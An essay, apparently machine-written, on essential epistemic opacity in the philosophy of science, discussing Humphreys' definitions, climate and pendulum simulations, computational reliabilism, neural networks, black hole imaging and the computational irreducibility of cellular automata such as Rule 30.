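# Essential epistemic opacity: what humans cannot know about complex computations, and what no knower could

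## What essential epistemic opacity means, and whose limit it could be

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who relies on it without knowing all the parts of it that matter. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) developed the idea for computer simulations, and other writers have since applied it to machine learning, scientific instruments and the human mind. They disagree about whether such processes are opaque only to humans, to every finite agent, or to every possible knower.

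A climate simulation is a typical case. HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, moves the climate forward in steps of 30 minutes, so a run that covers 400 years takes about seven million steps, each with a great many additions and multiplications. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) uses this model as his main example and reports that a low-resolution version took about four hours on one processor to simulate one month. If the processor performed a billion operations a second, a person who checked one operation a second, day and night, would need more than 450,000 years to check that simulated month. One application of HadCM3 gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, and nobody who uses that figure has followed the calculation behind it.

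### The definitions of 2004 and 2009

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys called the link between the start and the end of a simulation opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between. He also described the opposite state, transparency, in a passage that Greif quotes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is transparent to an agent who can break it up, from input to output, into modular steps that are methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination.

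Most later writers use the definitions from Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008; printed in *Synthese* in 2009), a reply to two philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who doubted that simulations raise new philosophical problems. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. Humphreys notes in a footnote that his 2004 book had only the first, weaker notion.

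The stronger definition requires only that X be unable to know all the elements together. A person can check any one addition in the climate run but cannot check them all. A process can therefore be essentially opaque to X even if X could know any single element of it.

Transparency in the 2004 account is not quite the opposite of opacity in the 2009 definitions. An engineer who has divided a simulation into fifty tested modules may well have acceptable modular steps without knowing every multiplication. Whether the process is opaque in the 2009 sense depends on whether single multiplications are epistemically relevant.

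### What each part of the definition does

Opacity is relative to an agent X, so the same process can be opaque to one agent and transparent to another. Humphreys did not restrict X to human beings. *Extending Ourselves* and the later article are about machines, but this kind of opacity existed before electronic computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* gives the example of the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution. Many human computers each did a small part of the arithmetic, and none of them needed to understand the whole. The process was opaque to them but, at least in principle, not to the master mathematician who brought the parts together and could check every step.

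The weaker definition includes a time t because an agent can learn. As San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, opacity in this sense depends on the agent's state of knowledge, which can improve until the agent knows everything relevant. The stronger definition has no t, and San Pedro reads it as the special case in which the agent's unchanging nature prevents it from ever knowing everything relevant. He also argues that opacity comes in degrees, since one agent can know more of a process than another does; an agent's nature then determines the least opacity a process can have for it.

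"Epistemically relevant" is the weakest part of the definition. An element is relevant, roughly, if an agent needs to know it to justify or explain the result. Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process, and he grants that one mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to keep. Beisbart objects that this leaves unclear what it takes to know an element, which could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or that it is correct. He objects that it also leaves unclear how large an element is. If elements are large, such as the state of the whole model at a given date, a scientist can read many of them off the output, so the simulation is hardly opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to know each one.

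A claim of opacity is incomplete without a stated purpose, partly because people need to know different things to justify a result than to explain it. Someone who wants to justify the figure of 0.44 metres by checking the arithmetic needs every addition, because one error could make everything after it wrong. Most of those additions are of little use in explaining the figure.

The remaining phrase, "given the nature of X", is the basis for the word "essentially". Greif takes essential opacity to mean that a concrete agent has no realistic way past its constraints. He warns against the stronger readings, that it is a property of the process alone or that it holds in every logically possible world. His view fits Humphreys's evidence that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand the computations. Humphreys dismissed the reply that people could in principle do the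 work without computers.

Much then depends on what is realistic. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* argues that simulations are opaque because developers neglect good software engineering, not because of human limits. Where that diagnosis is right, the opacity is not essential, since better practice would remove it without changing human nature. But the objection works only if the relevant elements are modules, because no standard of engineering will enable a person to check trillions of additions.

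Some recent writers leave the source of the opacity open. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses "Humphreys opacity" for cases where the responsible person cannot survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. He sets aside whether the cause is physical reality or only a judgment that looking would cost too much. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) likewise allows that opacity may be pragmatic or "ontological in character". The difference may not matter to a decision-maker with a deadline, but it matters for whether the opacity is essential, because an inspection that someone rejects as too expensive is still possible.

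### Changing the knower

If opacity is relative to an agent X, we can hold the process fixed and ask which agents it is opaque to. Humphreys mostly discussed what he called the hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, and left fully automated science for another occasion. The table goes further by listing five knowers with increasing powers.

| Knower | What this knower has | Name of the limit, if this knower fails |
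|---|---|---|
| An unaided person | A human brain and a human lifetime | Human limit |
| People with machines | The same brains, plus computers that calculate, search and summarise | Human limit, if the obstacle is what people can take in |
| A finite physical agent | Time, memory and energy in any finite amount | Limit on finite agents |
| A computing agent | An algorithm to follow, with unlimited time and memory | Limit on computing agents |
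| An unlimited knower | No restriction of speed, memory or method | Limit on any knower, or metaphysical limit |

An unaided person cannot follow every step of the climate run, but this is a human limit. An ordinary machine goes through all the steps, and a mind with the machine's speed and memory could record and inspect them. A task must be far larger to be beyond every finite agent. For example, a table with one entry for each string of 300 zeros and ones would have about 10^90 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

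Greif takes from Alan Turing the idea of a computing agent with a finite set of symbols, a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and unlimited memory. Such an agent can trace any computation that ends, however long it takes. Its limits must therefore lie in other kinds of tasks, typically questions about all programs or all inputs at once. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

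Not everyone accepts such a wide range for X. Under Beisbart's definition, which mentions only humans, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built it and applied it for the first time have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. This definition suits a study of scientific practice, but it cannot distinguish a human limit from a limit on finite agents, since both make things difficult for average scientists.

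Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from an agent's limitations nor changes when those limitations do, so accounts in Humphreys' tradition fail to explain it. The 2009 definition can cover such cases as processes that are opaque to every X, but Alvarado's objection is about explanation. If every agent in a wide range fails to know a process fully, the nature of any one of them probably doesn't explain why.

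### Why "opaque to any knower" needs a range

An omniscient agent knows every truth, and so knows every relevant element of every process. If such an agent counts as a possible X, then no process is opaque to all knowers, so by definition no process is metaphysically opaque.

Leaving out the omniscient agent does not help much, because of a theorem that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Medeiros (2017), in *The Contingent Unknowability of Facts and Its Relation with Informal, Epistemological Contexts*, explains that for any agent who is not omniscient, there is at least one truth that the agent cannot know. Let F be a truth that the agent S does not know; Medeiros imagines that there were 600 Spartans at Thermopylae instead of 300. The longer statement "F is true, and S does not know F" is then also true. If S knew this statement, S would know its first half, F. But nobody can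 know a falsehood, so the second half would also have to be true, and S would not know F. This is a contradiction, so S cannot know the longer statement.

S can learn about the Spartans, but the longer statement then becomes false, so S still never knows it. A historian who watches S can know it. So the theorem shows that for every agent short of omniscience, there are truths that agent cannot know. But these truths are about the agent's own ignorance, which will seldom be a relevant element of a climate run or a proof. Fitch's theorem is therefore not evidence that computations are opaque to everyone.

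To make a useful claim about "any knower", we have to specify which knowers we mean. They could be all agents that follow an algorithm, or all agents that learn about the world by physical measurement. Bohmian versions of quantum theory may describe a limit on the second group. In these theories, an elementary particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal. If such a theory is true, more computing speed and memory would not help a physical observer learn the velocity, though an omniscient agent would still know it.

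### Four things an agent may lack

Humphreys' definition is about knowledge of the elements of a process, which for a computation are usually its steps. A person who complains that a computation is opaque may mean something else.

One may want a prediction from a computation. Humphreys insists that a prediction, unlike a deduction, has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting, however good its equations. One can also want to know the output of a computation before it ends. Sometimes this is easy and requires no knowledge of the steps. For example, anyone who starts a program that sorts a million names knows the list will come out in alphabetical order.

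Assurance that the result is right is also a separate matter. Most people trust a pocket calculator without knowing how it works. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán defends a similar view of algorithms in general, which he calls computational reliabilism. It holds that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its output, even without insight into its internal mechanisms. If he is right, a scientist can be entitled to believe the result of an opaque process. Even full knowledge of the steps would not give complete assurance, because it would show whether the computer solved the model's equations correctly but not whether the model resembles the real climate.

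Finally, an agent may not understand why the result arises. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked them. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it exceeded 0.8 while two other variables exceeded 0.1. But she may not grasp that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

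Part of Susan's difficulty looks like another human limit. She could answer the question about the error by running the simulation again with the error in it. Beisbart replies that this takes a great deal of computer time for a large climate model, but that objection would not hold for a much faster mind. Her failure to see which earlier values were the reason for the later one is harder to explain by a lack of speed.

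### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. In the standard design, each unit multiplies each number it receives by another number, called a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time so that the outputs for a set of examples get closer to the desired ones. The large networks behind today's language models have many billions of weights.

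The account of opacity in the book *Extending Ourselves* already allowed for trained networks. Thagard's review of the same title lists two sources of opacity in it: a process may run too fast for people to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. A trained network has an explicit algorithm in the sense that all its arithmetic is specified, but it has no written procedure for telling cats from dogs. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* reports that the weights are too many for anyone to monitor their adjustment, that inspecting the finished model does not easily reveal its exact function, and that it is very hard to tell which patterns the model uses for its predictions. An engineer with access to the network can print every weight and repeat any single multiplication by hand, and still not know what in a photograph the network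 responds to.

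## A computer simulation that no person can check step by step

Scientists usually simulate a system because they cannot solve its equations with pen and paper. The equations for air or sea water, for example, describe how fast temperature, pressure and velocity change at every point. A programmer replaces continuous space with a grid of cells and continuous time with short steps. At each step, the computer calculates the new values in each cell from the old values in that cell and its neighbours.

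A modest simulation run with a million cells, 100,000 time steps and 100 arithmetical operations per cell per step contains 10^13 operations. A processor that performs a billion operations a second would finish the run in less than three hours, but a person who checked one operation a second without a break would need about 317,000 years.

Humphreys denies that any person or group could reproduce the computations. For a run of this size, his claim is more convincing about one person than about groups. A million people could divide up the operations and finish in 116 days, working day and night. Each would know only a millionth of the calculation, so it would remain opaque to every one of them, and it is debatable whether the group as a whole would know anything. Larger runs are beyond the reach of groups too. The fastest supercomputers carry out more than 10^18 operations a second, and eight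 billion people would need about four years to check one second of that work.

Checking by hand would also be a poor way to find errors. A person who made one mistake per million operations would make ten million mistakes checking the smaller run, probably far more than the computer made. So even someone who had the 317,000 years would have better reason to trust the computer than the check.

### The dispute with Frigg and Reiss

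Frigg and Reiss took roughly the view that a very long calculation is a practical nuisance rather than a problem for philosophy. Humphreys quotes them as saying that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems" and that philosophers would understand simulations better if they used what they already know about scientific models. He agreed that the older work on models helps, but he thought simulations did raise new philosophical problems.

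Frigg and Reiss compare an ordinary pendulum, which has a tractable model, with a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first. People can solve the double pendulum's equations only numerically, which in practice means by computer. Frigg and Reiss say that the move from tractable to intractable mathematics does not change our understanding of how the equations relate to the world, because the terms, such as those for angles, keep the same empirical interpretation.

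Humphreys replies that this deals only with what the symbols mean. Scientists also have to apply the equations by deriving numbers they can compare with observations, and a theory can have a fully specified meaning and still be impossible to apply. His example is chemistry. Quantum mechanics is the basic theory of molecules, but chemists can calculate energy levels directly from it only for the smallest ones. For larger molecules they have to use approximations, and their choice depends partly on what their computers can handle.

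In a second argument, Frigg and Reiss imagine that mathematicians introduce a new class of functions that solve the intractable equations. They say this would not change how the model relates to the world. Humphreys thinks it would, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. He adds that even if such functions are introduced, the methods scientists cannot avoid today are still philosophically interesting, just as Ptolemy's method of computing planetary orbits is.

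Both sides seem partly right. The meaning of an equation does not depend on how anyone solves it, but a person's reasons for believing the solution do. Someone who derives the motion of an ordinary pendulum can inspect the derivation, while someone who simulates a double pendulum on a computer has to rely on a process that nobody followed. Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the general problem of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities.

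It is less clear that the difficulty is new, because scientists relied on unchecked work by colleagues long before there were computers. Humphreys answers that the sources of opacity are different, since from the 1940s onwards machines made the details of parts of the process "completely inaccessible to humans". That is too strong if it means that nobody can look at a given detail. If the computer stored each of the 10^13 results as an eight-byte number, the record would fill about 80 terabytes, or a handful of large disks. Anyone could then look up any entry, although no person could read them all.

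### What "impossible" means

One question about the definition of essential opacity is how strictly to read the word "impossible". Frigg and Reiss wrote of a future computer that calculates all the states instantly. Humphreys called this a philosophical fantasy, like the idea that people could do the work without computers. People did work through the first versions of a few simulations by hand, including Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but almost no current simulation is small enough to do this way.

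Humphreys' reason is that philosophers have to choose an idealised knower that suits their purpose. Many economists have replaced the perfectly rational agent with a more realistic one, and he wants philosophers of science to do something similar. He still allows arguments about what is possible in principle when philosophers use them to show that some knowledge is out of reach even then. The sentence in which he compares the two kinds of limit is garbled in print: "just as humans cannot in principle see atoms, neither can humans in principle".

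Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) goes through the possible meanings of "impossible". If it means involving a contradiction, then the run of 10^13 operations is not essentially opaque to anyone, since a person could live for 317,000 years without contradiction. If it means conflicting with a person's essence, we need a theory of what that essence includes. Philosophers have disputed this since Aristotle, and Durán and Formanek expect that somebody would have to settle it by decree. If it means conflicting with the laws of physics, we have to say which physics, because Newton's theory and Einstein's allow different things. Also, biology, rather than any known law of physics, rules out a person living long enough to check the run.

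Durán and Formanek settle on a common-sense reading, in which the limits are those of human action: finite time, space and mental capacity. They point out that this slightly changes the definition, since X could previously be any agent and is now a human being.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) gives a more practical reading for machine learning. He takes the impossibility to depend on an agent's limited resources, such as time, money and computing power. Better techniques of analysis can therefore narrow the range of what is impossible, though some systems may stay opaque whatever the technique. This reading describes a working engineer's situation well. Taken literally, however, it makes essential opacity depend on a budget. Two laboratories with equally able staff could differ in what is essentially opaque to them because one had won a larger grant, even though the grant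 does not change the nature of its staff.

Greif's view has a milder form of the same problem. He treats opacity as a relation between a particular process and a situated agent, one whose thinking depends on its circumstances as well as its brain, and those circumstances include its budget. But he also requires that there be no realistic way past the constraint, which avoids the worst of the problem because many laboratories could realistically get a larger computer.

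Beisbart defines opacity in terms of difficulty rather than impossibility, because defining it in terms of impossibility would imply that nobody can ever overcome it. His account considers only humans, but it leaves open whether the relevant agent today might be a person coupled to a machine.

To find out whose limits make a case opaque, it seems best to hold people's brains and lifetimes fixed, since people cannot easily change them, and to let their tools vary. On this reading, the run of 10^13 operations is still essentially opaque to a person, because even software that checks every step cannot make a person take them all in.

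### A pendulum and degrees of opacity

San Pedro, for whom opacity comes in degrees down to a floor set by the agent's nature, asks how far scientists can reduce it in a simulation. For the run above, if every operation counts equally, the floor for one person is a little over 99.98 per cent. San Pedro's own example is much smaller. A pendulum of length L that makes an angle θ with the vertical obeys the equation

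d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. San Pedro treats the computer's step-by-step solution of this equation as an opaque process. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. (At 10 degrees the two differ by about half a per cent.) A physicist can therefore replace the equation with

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) θ = 0,

which has the solution θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the angle at which someone lets the pendulum go. A student can derive this on one page and check every line. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce the opacity of a simulation, in the limiting case to nothing, and that we therefore cannot say in general that simulations are necessarily opaque.

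One may object that once the cosine formula replaces the numerical method, there is no longer a computer simulation. San Pedro answers that the word "simulation" often covers the whole activity of choosing a model, simplifying it, calculating and plotting, and that the formula and the numerical method both produce a table of numbers. This is a fair point about the word, but the original step-by-step run is still as opaque as it was. The physicist has found a second, transparent process that gives nearly the same numbers for small swings and wrong ones for large swings. For example, a pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees takes about 18 per cent longer over each swing than the cosine formula implies.

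San Pedro acknowledges that expert simplifications reduce opacity but add uncertainty about the model. He also considers whether they only move the opacity from the computer into the expert's judgment. If so, the opacity has probably become less serious, because another person can learn why an expert made a substitution but can't learn 10^13 steps.

The pendulum also lets us test the argument about new functions. San Pedro describes the full equation as beyond standard analytic methods, but it has an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions, which Niels Henrik Abel and Carl Jacobi introduced in the 1820s. The introduction of these functions is the kind of event that Frigg and Reiss imagined. Humphreys predicted that the opacity would then disappear, but it did so only partly. With elliptic functions, a mathematician can prove how the time of a swing depends on its width, for all widths,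 without following any run. But getting a number still requires calculating values of the functions, which takes many small steps, as it does for a cosine.

In *Mathematische Opazität* (2018), as Beisbart reports, Andreas Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster distinguish several aspects of opacity and argue that only the mathematical one is peculiar to simulations. The other aspects also occur elsewhere. The people who calculated de Prony's tables did not see the whole, because the labour was divided, and most users of a microscope cannot say what happens inside it. A simulation of a double pendulum is also mathematically opaque. Its equations are known and short, but the only way to get from them to the result is a long calculation, and there is no formula from which a mathematician could see why the result comes out as it does.

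If there is no shorter route from the equations to the result, even a faster mind has to take the long one, though it would finish sooner. Mathematical opacity of this kind is therefore not simply a lack of speed. Whether a shorter route exists is a mathematical question, and the answer is the same for every knower.

### Trusting a result that nobody has checked

Most simulations that matter to science have no such shortcut, and scientists believe their results anyway. Durán and Formanek ask what justifies this belief. They treat a computation as an argument that justifies the result by leading to it step by step from the model's assumptions. The process is opaque to an agent who does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them, meaning check them in a finite time that is realistic for that agent. If justified belief required a survey, scientists would not be justified in believing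 the results of any large simulation.

Better software engineering, which Julian Newman recommends, would not be enough, because well-made software is designed to hide lower-level details from the people who work on it. Durán and Formanek turn instead to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge they take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that makes one good cup will probably make another, but a good cup made by luck on an unreliable machine gives no reason to expect a second.

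Computational reliabilism replaces the belief-forming process in Goldman's theory with a simulation. Goldman does not require believers to know that their process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do not require this for the belief itself either, but they add that a scientist who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons. The strongest is verification and validation. Verifying a program means showing that it solves the model's equations correctly, for example by running it on problems with known solutions. Validating a model means comparing its results with measurements. The second source is robustness analysis, in which scientists build several models with different structures and check whether the same result appears in all of them. The third is the record of which techniques have worked and which have failed. The fourth is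 expert judgment, which is weak on its own, although Durán and Formanek think it counts for more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

Their example of robustness comes from Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who in 2010 compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions connected by travel. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both. The share of the population affected was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the regional model, and Ajelli's team traced this to its assumption that people within a region mix evenly. The agreement is a good reason to believe the timing, which does not seem to depend on the details of either model. But the team gave both models the same starting conditions, and a mistake in those could have made both results wrong.

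A method for establishing reliability may itself be opaque. If a program draws its starting values from a faulty random-number generator, good code elsewhere does not help, so people need evidence that the generator is reliable, and that the test they use on it is reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. Beisbart objects instead that if opacity means nobody can check the computation by hand, only verification addresses it, because validation is about whether the model resembles the world. He is right about the distinction, though a program full of arithmetical errors would seldom match measurements unless someone had adjusted it to do so.

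Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, including neural networks, and sorted the indicators of reliability into three types. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and the handling of data. Others concern the science, such as whether the concepts and theories in the algorithm are sound. The rest are social and concern whether other researchers replicate the results, debate them and find that they fit established knowledge.

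To show why performance is not enough, Durán describes a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported a score of 0.954 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the first score did not come just from memorising the examples. Durán accepts that the network sorted the photographs well, but denies that this justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of their face, since what counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions that do not appear in a photograph.

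Durán acknowledges that the theory has gaps. He does not settle how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. He also reports a problem that Humphreys raised in 2020 while defending a form of reliabilism. A process can err rarely enough to count as reliable, yet its few errors can be very serious, such as a false result that leads to the collapse of a bridge.

### Reliable but not understood

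A climate scientist may have good reason to trust the predicted sea-level rise of 0.44 metres and still want to know why the model gave 0.44 rather than, say, 0.32. Beisbart distinguishes three levels at which she could look for an explanation. The first two, the electrical states of the hardware and the operations of the program, are far too detailed for a person to trace. The third is the model itself. At this level, the explanation is that the simulated climate started in a certain state and developed according to certain equations, which the program solved well enough, and that this led to 0.44. She can understand this explanation, so in one sense she can know why the result arose.

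According to Beisbart, she still does not understand it. He draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, for whom understanding includes the ability to reason about nearby cases. The scientist would need to be able to tell how the sea-level rise would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which changes would have produced 0.32, and nobody can work this out in their head.

Climate scientists often change a program and run it again, but more runs do not always bring understanding. Beisbart cites a study in which Matthew Collins and colleagues varied the ocean settings in the climate model HadCM3. They learned what would happen under several different settings, but wrote at the end that the next stage was to understand why the simulations showed only small changes.

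Knowing every step of a simulation would not be enough to tell someone what it represents. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows each molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it. Greif argues more generally that a single operation in a computer model is like a letter of the alphabet, which means nothing alone, whereas one brush stroke in a painting may depict a feature of the subject. The same addition could be part of a climate model or a payroll program. People can tell what the model represents only at a higher level, where they interpret its output.

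A person fast enough to check every step might therefore still not understand the simulation. Understanding often also requires the right concepts. People already have concepts such as turbulence and temperature for water, but some models of interacting agents produce patterns that scientists first have to find words for. Someone who wants a simulation to explain the climate, and not only predict it, needs more than indicators that the simulation is reliable. This is not an objection to computational reliabilism as an account of justified belief.

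### Pictures of black holes

Current astronomy has both kinds of problem. The Event Horizon Telescope is a worldwide network of radio telescopes with roughly the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. It produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) explains why such an image takes so much computation. Each pair of telescopes samples only a small part of the incoming signal, and very different images fit the same sparse and noisy data. The algorithms have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image is, to arrive at a single picture.

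The work takes years. The team published the first image in 2019 from observations made in 2017, and an image that appeared in 2025 used data from 2021. The present network observes for about a week a year, and the first phase of a planned extension would raise this to about three months. Astronomers therefore have a strong reason to use machine learning for some of the analysis, even if nobody can follow how it reaches its results.

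Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can trust an opaque imaging algorithm, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the algorithm explainable. This view is close to computational reliabilism. The case makes them optimistic, because if scientists can establish reliability for an object they can neither visit nor experiment on, they can probably do so in easier fields. However, independent checks also take time. Astronomers would save little time if they had to repeat every analysis with a slower method, so the benefit depends on how far checks on some images support trust in the rest.

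Doboszewski and Elder are less optimistic about the simulations astronomers use to interpret their observations. These simulations model hot, magnetised plasma in the strong gravity near a black hole, and researchers use them to infer properties of the source. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, Doboszewski and Elder find the simulations opaque in a way that does cause trouble. They mean opacity in the sense that the philosopher Eric Winsberg applied to climate models, where modellers do not fully understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures. Machine learning that relies on such simulations has the same problem, even if the neural network itself is perfectly transparent.

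Checking the steps of a plasma simulation would not help either, because every operation could be correct while the modellers still did not know which of their assumptions was wrong. But they might find the faulty assumption later, through better observations or a better model, without following any run in detail. So far this looks like opacity at a time, which research may remove, and there is no evidence yet that it is essential.

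### Whose limit this is

The inability to check 10^13 steps is a human limit, as it was for the climate run. The same is true of every completed simulation, however large, because a finite machine has already carried out all its steps. An agent could check them by repeating every operation and comparing the results, which would take more resources than the original run, but not vastly more.

Whether tools can remove the limit for people depends on what it means to know a step. A second program can repeat every operation and report that all of them were correct. If knowing a step only means knowing that it was correct, a person with good reason to trust the report knows all 10^13 steps, and the process is no longer opaque to them. If it means knowing what the step was, the report doesn't help, and only a different kind of mind could know them all. Humphreys wrote that no human can "examine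 and justify" every element, which favours the stricter reading, but the weaker one is enough for people who only want to rely on the result.

Understanding is also difficult partly because humans are slow, as the case of Susan suggested. The rest of the difficulty is having the right concepts, and speed doesn't automatically help with that. A fast checker without the concept of turbulence would understand the glass of water less well than a slow physicist who has it.

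## A cellular automaton whose future can be found only by running it

Cellular automata are the easiest place to study whether a long calculation has a shorter route to its result. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change together, step by step, according to one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is either live (1) or dead (0), and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can be live or dead in eight combinations, and a rule gives the middle cell a new state for each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

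Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour are both dead, the cell copies the state of its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that state. These are the first rows from a single live cell:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
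| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Under Rule 30, for example, the middle cell is live at step 1, so at step 2 it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. That neighbour is also live, so the middle cell dies. After a few hundred steps, Rule 90 has produced nested triangles, while Rule 30 has produced some regular stripes on the left and apparent disorder elsewhere.

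### A shortcut for Rule 90

Rule 90 in effect adds up the two neighbours and records only whether the sum is odd. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way, since each number in it is the sum of the two numbers above, so the live cells lie exactly where the numbers in Pascal's triangle are odd. After n steps, the cell d places to the right of the start (or to the left, if d is negative) is live if and only if n − d is even and the binomial coefficient

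C(n, k), with k = (n − d)/2,

is odd. To test this, write n and k in binary. C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every place where k has one.

In binary, 1,024 is a 1 followed by ten zeros, so only k = 0 and k = 1,024 pass the test. This means only two cells are live at step 1,024, one on each side of the start at a distance of 1,024 cells. Finding this by running the automaton would take more than a million cell updates.

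According to Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), running Rule 90 for n steps takes time proportional to n², because the pattern can widen by two cells at each step. Writing down the nth row directly takes only time proportional to n.

### Rule 30, for which nobody knows a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered 30,000 dollars for answers to three questions about the centre column, the cells directly below the starting cell. He asked whether the column ever begins to repeat, whether live and dead cells are equally frequent in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. Running the automaton takes about n². The column does not begin to repeat within its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are live, but that does not settle what happens later.

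If p, q and r are the states of the left, middle and right cells, the new state under Rule 30 is p + q + r + qr, where the result is again 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Wolfram traces the difficulty to the product qr. Without it, the rule would be Rule 150, for which mathematicians have a complete algebraic theory.

In a partial result from 1986, Erica Jen proved that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. The argument is short for neighbouring columns, because one can calculate from them the column to their left, then the next one, and so on. If both columns repeated from some step onwards, every column to their left would repeat from that step with the same period. A column far enough to the left is still dead at that step and for a full period afterwards, so it would have to stay dead forever. But it does not, because the pattern's left edge moves one cell at each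 step and eventually reaches it. This argument does not work for the centre column alone. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition, a column that never changes, for every starting row with finitely many live cells, but leaves the general question open.

If a fair coin decides each starting cell, every later cell is live with probability one half, which answers the question about frequencies for random starting rows. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves this using a false lemma, under which a fair coin differs from any second coin with probability one half, even if the second depends on the first. The lemma fails when the second coin always matches the first, because then they never differ. The result is still correct, because changing the starting cell t places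 to the left of a given cell always changes that cell's state after t steps, and that starting cell is independent of the others. But the result doesn't apply to a starting row with one live cell, because that row isn't random.

The column next to the centre of Rule 150 has a shortcut, because its nth cell depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or odd number of zeros. A machine with four internal states can work this out by reading the digits of n from last to first. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column to prove that any such machine for that column needs at least 8,191 states. A machine that large, or a shortcut of another kind, could still exist.

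### Computational irreducibility and weak emergence

Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method gives its later states with significantly less work than running it. A faster computer can perform the same steps sooner but cannot skip them, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explains. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes the idea figuratively as "there is no formula that directly gives step n".

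This mixes the claim that nobody can skip the earlier steps with the claim that nobody can save time. The digits of π illustrate the difference. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit required finding all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, although Wolfram points out that the effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

Zwirn and Delahaye try to make the idea exact. They call an automaton irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, must along the way produce data from which one can quickly compute each earlier state. Such a program has to follow the automaton's steps closely, though it need not copy them exactly. They prove that no program can compute the nth state of an irreducible automaton substantially faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation. The definition has to cover all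 n because, for any single n, a very fast program can simply print the answer.

They do not prove that any particular example is irreducible. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and the powers of 2 written in decimal notation. Including the powers of 2 looks like a mistake, because ten squarings take us from 2 to 2^1,024, and with fast multiplication this method needs far less time for large powers than writing out all the earlier ones. Whether Rule 30 is irreducible is an open question, and it may remain open for a long time because mathematicians have very few methods for proving that a calculation must take many steps.

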